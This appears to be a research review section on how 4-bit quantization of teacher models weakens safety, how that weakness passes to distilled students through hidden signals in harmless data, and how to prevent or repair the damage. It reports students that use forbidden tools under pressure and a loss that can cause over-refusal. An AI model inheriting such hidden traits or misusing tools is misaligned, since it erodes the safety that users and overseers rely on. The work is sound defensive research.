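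Comparing the student's internal activity before and after training can sometimes reveal a trait that the tests didn't look for. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, the average change in some students' activity raised the scores of words such as "cats" and "eagle", which identified the teacher's favorite animal. This worked when the teacher had been altered with a steering vector, but for students of prompted teachers the words were mostly meaningless. Those students had acquired the preference just as strongly, so finding nothing this way is not evidence that a student is unaffected.

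## How to prevent or repair the damage

A developer can act on the teacher, the data it generates or the student. Researchers have tested several repairs on quantized models, but no published test appears to have used a repaired model as a teacher and then measured its students. Tang and Yen measured students after several remedies, but their teachers had been changed by training rather than quantization.

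### Higher precision where it matters

The simplest precaution is to generate the alignment data with the full-precision teacher. The developer sends harmful and borderline requests to that model and everything else to the 4-bit copy. Suppose those requests make up 5 percent of the prompts, and the full-precision model takes 3.25 times as long per reply, in line with the speedup Frantar and colleagues measured. Generating the whole dataset then takes about 11 percent longer than with the 4-bit copy alone, and the developer needs the extra GPUs only for the full-precision replies.

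An 8-bit copy takes half the memory of the original, and Kaya's 8-bit builds showed no clear shift in safety. Multilingual tests in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* also support using 8 bits. The table shows the percentage of safe replies to harmful requests from MultiJail. LLM.int8() and FP8 both use 8 bits.

| Model and language | Full precision | FP8 | LLM.int8() | AWQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit |
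|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2 | 14.6 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 31.9 | 30.4 | 28.3 | 24.7 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 80.2 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arabic | 81.4 | 79.2 | 81.8 | 77.6 | 72.3 |

The 8-bit copies lost at most 3.6 points, while the 4-bit copies lost up to 16.5. The worst 4-bit copy, Llama quantized with GPTQ, also lost 42 points on SafetyBench, so its damage went well beyond refusals. Nonsensical replies didn't count as safe, which may explain part of the drops. But another 8-bit method, SmoothQuant, damaged Gemma-7B so badly that it gave only invalid or irrelevant replies.

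This precaution doesn't cover the rest of the dataset. If the 4-bit copy writes the replies about algebra and cooking, any hidden signal in them still reaches the student.

A developer who has to use 4 bits throughout can make several builds and keep one that passes the paired safety test. Q4_K_M, for example, held up well in Kaya's tests and in Kadadekar's audit, as scored by judge models. The only extra work is making and testing the builds, but the chosen build may have scored well by luck. If five builds are equally safe and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the build with the best score will on average seem about 2.3 points safer than it is. Retesting that build on new prompts gives an unbiased score.

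### Quantizing with safety in the objective

Ordinary quantization methods compare the copy only with the original model. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, add a second point of reference, the base model as it was before alignment training. Their loss pulls the quantized model toward the aligned model and pushes it away from the base model:

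L = KL(p_aligned ‖ p_quantized) − α · KL(p_base ‖ p_quantized).

The first term covers the 500 tokens with the highest probability in the aligned model, and the second covers the 500 whose probabilities differ most between the aligned and base models. The constant α, set to 0.75, controls the strength of the push.

The method keeps the original weights W fixed and learns a matrix T for each layer. It multiplies the weights by T before rounding them, and multiplies the inputs X by the inverse of T. At full precision the layer's output stays the same, because WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X), so T affects only the rounding errors.

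Wee and colleagues rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, which does more damage than rounding the weights alone. The table gives their method's accuracy on SafetyBench, in percent, next to that of the strongest earlier method they tested.

| Model | Full precision | OSTQuant | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

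With the loss function, Llama-3.1-8B regained about half of what it had lost under OSTQuant, but Qwen2-7B regained only a tenth. The time needed for a 7-billion-parameter model rose only from 22 minutes to 26. The Llama-3.1-8B result may be slightly too high, because the chosen α was the best of five values tried on that same model and test. The neighboring values, 0.5 and 1, scored 58.1 and 59.0.

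SafetyBench is a weak test of this method, because a model can stop refusing harmful requests and still score well on it. Wee and colleagues partly address this weakness by also testing on AdvBench, where their quantized copy of Qwen2-7B resisted harmful requests better than copies made with other methods. They report that test for only one model, and they leave weight-only quantization, the usual kind for a teacher, to future work.

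Minimizing this loss could also produce a teacher that refuses too often, because the loss can keep falling after the quantized model matches the aligned one. Suppose a reply can begin only with "I", as in a refusal, or with "Sure". The aligned model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.5. Leaving out constants, a quantized copy that matches the aligned model exactly has a loss of −0.58, while one that gives "I" a probability of 0.99 has a lower loss, −1.26. The evaluation didn't include over-refusal.

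According to the paper's appendix, with α at 1 and the whole vocabulary included, the loss is lowest when the quantized model matches the aligned one. The same example contradicts this, and in practice that version raised perplexity above 69,000. Limiting the second term to the tokens that differ most kept perplexity at 8.43.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety* takes the simpler approach of keeping the most safety-relevant weights at 16 bits. It scores each weight by the squared gradient of the model's loss on AdvBench, minus the same quantity on ordinary instructions, and adds a similar score for fairness. With 60 percent of the weights protected, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies to 66.1 percent of the Korean requests, compared with 9.6 percent under plain AWQ.

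That result is hard to interpret, because the full-precision model scored only 15.2 percent. Protecting weights should bring a copy closer to its original, but this copy scored 51 points higher. The method also uses an average of 11.2 bits per weight, so an 8-bit copy would be smaller. Protecting only 20 percent of the weights lowers the average to 6.4 bits. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful prompts, that version of Llama had an attack success rate of 6.7 percent, compared with 9.7 percent for the original, but it lost 2.7 points on SafetyBench.

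### Repairing a model after quantization

Q-resafe, the repair method that Chen and colleagues propose, trains the quantized model to prefer its original's replies. Both models answer the same prompts, and the method labels the original's reply as the better one every time. It then applies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. For each pair the loss is

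−log σ(β[log r(better) − log r(worse)]),

where r is a reply's probability under the model being repaired divided by its probability before the repair, β is a constant and σ is the logistic function. Training lowers the loss by making the better reply more likely relative to the worse one.

The method ranks weights by the size of each weight times its gradient, which estimates how important the weight is for safety, and updates only the highest-ranked ones. It recalculates the ranking every 1,000 steps and rounds the correction into the same low-precision format as the rest of the model.

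Updating the top 60 percent of the weights lowered the attack success rate of a 4-bit Llama-2-7B from 42.2 to 1.8 percent in 1.2 GPU hours. Updating all of them lowered it to 1.6 percent in 2.1 hours, and updating only 20 percent lowered it to 13.9 percent. In a separate comparison, ordinary DPO did as well as Q-resafe but took three to eight times as long. So preference training restores refusals, and selecting weights mainly saves time.

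The 42.2 percent matches the model's QLoRA build, whose refusals probably suffered more from fine-tuning than from rounding. The results therefore show that preference training can restore lost refusals, but they say less about rounding damage in particular. For AWQ, Chen and colleagues skipped the training and kept the important weights at 16 bits. At a sampling temperature of 0.95, the attack success rate was 29.8 percent for the original, 37.1 for plain AWQ and 30.6 for the protected version. (The 42.4 percent given earlier for this AWQ build matches a different sampling setting in the detailed results, one where the original scored 25.1. The like-for-like increases are therefore 7.3 and 17.3 points, not 12.6.)

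Wee and colleagues object that Q-resafe needs curated data and gives up some of the savings from quantization by mixing precisions. Much of this objection doesn't hold, because the two models generate the training pairs themselves and only the AWQ version keeps weights at 16 bits.

Repairing a quantized teacher this way requires replies from the full-precision original, and a developer who has those replies could train the student on them directly. The repair makes more sense when the teacher will answer many more alignment prompts, or when it has to stay in memory to score a student's text.

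### Projecting onto a safety subspace

*Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026) proposes projecting the parameters of quantized models back into "safety-aligned subspaces", and explores this for their adapters, the weights that LoRA adds. The idea builds on *Safe LoRA* (2024), which derives the subspace from the difference in weights between the aligned and unaligned versions of a model (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026).

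For each layer, *Safe LoRA* takes the fine-tuning update ΔW, computes its projection CΔW onto the subspace, and measures how similar the two are:

⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ · ‖CΔW‖).

One repair method projects an update onto a safety subspace and replaces the update with its projection if the cosine similarity between the two is below a threshold. For example, if the update is (0.3, 0.4) and the safety subspace is the first axis, the projection is (0.3, 0) and the similarity is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, the projection would replace the update, removing its second component. The projection needs no further training.

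The rounding error, however, is in the quantized weights beneath the adapter, and the projection leaves those weights unchanged. Projecting the error would produce weights that no longer fit the allowed 4-bit values. The method is therefore better suited to repairing damage from fine-tuning than from rounding.

Even against damage from fine-tuning, *Safe LoRA* can have only a small effect. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on data with up to 20 percent malicious examples, and *Safe LoRA* lowered the average share of harmful replies only from 37.3 to 30.5 percent. A newer version, *CSULoRA* (2026), may do better. It splits each update into parts that overlap with the subspace fully, partly or not at all, and shrinks the last two instead of applying a threshold. The paper reports substantially fewer successful attacks than with earlier methods and little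 loss of usefulness, but it too tested damage from fine-tuning rather than quantization.

### Alignment that withstands noise

A developer can also strengthen the original model before quantizing it. Liu and colleagues first give it 100 steps of ordinary safety training. They then add a short stage that estimates each update by testing the model with small random changes to its weights:

g = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) · v.

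Here θ is the model's weights, v is a random direction, β is the size of the change and f is the loss on safety data. These updates, averaged over many directions, lower the loss across a neighborhood of weights instead of at a single point, so a later disturbance should do less harm. Liu and colleagues concentrate the updates on the layers where noise or quantization weakens safety most.

The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, in percent, as scored by two judge models.

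| Stage | HarmBench judge, 16-bit | HarmBench judge, 4-bit | Llama Guard 3, 16-bit | Llama Guard 3, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7 | 21.0 | 8.3 | 18.3 |
| After ordinary safety training | 6.7 | 9.0 | 5.7 | 8.3 |
| After the noise stage | 7.0 | 9.0 | 5.7 | 7.3 |

Ordinary safety training reduced the rise caused by 4-bit rounding from 10.3 to 2.3 points by the first judge's count, and the noise stage barely changed that. This may be because ordinary training widened the margins of borderline refusals. The noise stage helped more when activations were also in 4 bits, lowering the two rates by 2.3 and 7.3 points.

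Choosing layers may not be necessary. In a separate test with 4-bit weights, applying the noise stage without choosing layers gave rates of 6.7 and 5.7 percent, lower than with the chosen layers.

The noise stage adds only about two and a half minutes to 19 minutes of safety training. But Kaya found that the effect of rounding depends on the particular errors, so random noise is an imperfect substitute. The method partly allows for this by including quantization when it selects layers. The safety training also lowered the 4-bit model's average score on general tasks from 65.3 to 62.7 percent.

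### Filtering, mixing and rewriting the data

If the teacher has already generated the training data, a safety classifier can find harmful replies. Replacing them with the full-precision model's replies to the same prompts is better than deleting them, because it keeps refusals in the data. Filtering is less effective against hidden signals. In Tang and Yen's experiments, neither keeping only correct answers nor excluding divergence tokens removed the teacher's influence.

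Tang and Yen got better results by replacing some of the harm-accepting teacher's replies with the original teacher's replies to the same questions. The table shows the students' harm avoidance, in percent.

| Share of replies from the original teacher | Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.0 | 28.1 |
| 25% | 39.3 | 35.3 |
| 50% | 47.4 | 38.2 |
| 75% | 49.2 | 46.5 |
| 100% | 45.6 | 44.7 |

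Replacing a quarter of the quantized teacher's replies with full-precision ones recovered roughly half of the lost safety in both students. The exact fractions are uncertain because changing only the random seed sometimes shifted a student's score by several points. Still, this is a practical option for a developer who can generate some full-precision replies but not a full dataset of them.

Rewriting was less dependable. Tang and Yen had a third model paraphrase each reply, hoping to break up the teacher's particular wording. The next table shows how many points lower a student's harm avoidance was when it learned from the harm-accepting teacher rather than the original.

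| Student | No rewriting | Rewritten by Ministral-8B | Rewritten by Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.5 | 12.9 | 33.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 6.1 | −0.2 | 19.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 16.6 | 10.0 | 12.2 |

Rewriting by Ministral reduced the loss in all three students, but rewriting by Granite more than doubled it in two of them. Tang and Yen still found a significant gap between students of the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers for every combination of rewriter and student.

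The choice of rewriter also had its own effect. Qwen2.5-7B students that learned from the original teacher ended up 14.5 points below the untrained model when Ministral rewrote the replies and 18.6 points above it when Granite did.

Paraphrasing may fail because it keeps too much of the wording. When Qwen2.5-7B paraphrased the replies, more than 90 percent of the words at divergence tokens still appeared somewhere in the new reply, and 63 to 66 percent were divergence tokens again, compared with 6 to 12 percent of randomly chosen words.

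### Changing or retraining the student

Choosing a student with a different base model from the teacher's should weaken hidden transfer, but it isn't a complete defense, because Tang and Yen's main results come from such pairs. Any student can also imitate compliant replies in the training data, whatever its base model.

The remaining option is to retrain the student after distillation. Tang and Yen compared supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 safety replies with DPO on 5,000 pairs that used the same prompts. The table gives harm avoidance and compliance with HarmBench requests, both in percent.

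| Student and teacher | Harm avoidance: before | Fine-tuned | DPO | Compliance: before | Fine-tuned | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original teacher | 45.6 | 3.1 | 52.1 | 21.0 | 60.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harm-accepting teacher | 31.0 | 3.5 | 39.3 | 20.5 | 60.0 | 4.0 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, original teacher | 44.7 | 7.6 | 72.5 | 9.0 | 64.5 | 0.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, harm-accepting teacher | 28.1 | 4.1 | 65.5 | 7.0 | 61.0 | 0.5 |

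Supervised fine-tuning made every student much less safe and less accurate on reasoning questions. This doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning is harmful in general, because its peak learning rate was 20 times the one used for DPO. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it lowered attack success rates, though by less than DPO did.

DPO raised harm avoidance in all four students. The gap between the two teachers' students narrowed from 16.6 to 7.0 points for Granite, but only from 14.6 to 12.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. A version of DPO with examples modeled on the harm-avoidance test did no better at narrowing the gap.

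A student can be safe enough to use without matching its control. After DPO, the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm more often than the other Granite student had before DPO. Part of its improvement was general caution, though, since it also chose the practical option less often when only property was at risk (75.4 percent of cases, down from 92.7).

Some of the repair also depended on the tool's name. Tang and Yen tested whether the same Granite student would use a forbidden tool under pressure. DPO lowered the rate from 74.6 to 26.3 percent when the tool had an obviously harmful name, but only from 86.3 to 70.6 percent when it had a harmless one. Even the larger drop is doubtful, because the student left more than half of the scenarios unfinished and the test counted those as safe. Counting them as failures would raise the 26.3 percent to about 81.

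The results for refusal are more encouraging. DPO lowered the Qwen2.5-7B students' compliance by 14 to 16.5 points, as much as the largest loss estimated earlier for a student of a quantized teacher. The preference labels should come from a full-precision model or from people, because a quantized judge could reintroduce the bias the training is meant to remove.

A developer who plans to run the student in 8 bits could instead repair it during quantization. *Q-realign* adjusts the quantization settings to move the model's activity on harmful prompts away from its activity on harmless ones, while trying to keep the harmless activity unchanged. In the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B models, this lowered harmful replies from 37.3 to 7.6 percent on average and reduced accuracy by 0.7 points. The method takes about 40 minutes on a consumer graphics card. Tan and colleagues tested models with up to 9 billion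 weights, none of which had inherited its faults from a teacher.

### Matching the remedy to the route

Visible transfer is the easier problem because the developer can find the bad replies. Using the full-precision teacher to answer the alignment prompts prevents most of it. Repairing the quantized teacher with preference training should also help, since it changes the replies that the student will copy.

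Remedies for hidden transfer need to cover the whole dataset. Options include using an 8-bit teacher, mixing in replies from the full-precision teacher on every subject, or choosing a student with a different base model. Preference training on the student can help with both kinds of transfer because it acts on behavior regardless of the cause, but Tang and Yen's results suggest that some hidden influence will remain.

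A repaired teacher may still weaken its students' safety behavior, even if it passes every refusal test itself. Its weights still contain the rounding error E, plus a correction that cancels E's effect on refusals. The teacher's harmless text might reflect E more than the correction, so a student trained on that text could learn the error without the repair. This follows from the earlier approximation for a single training step, and no one has tested it.
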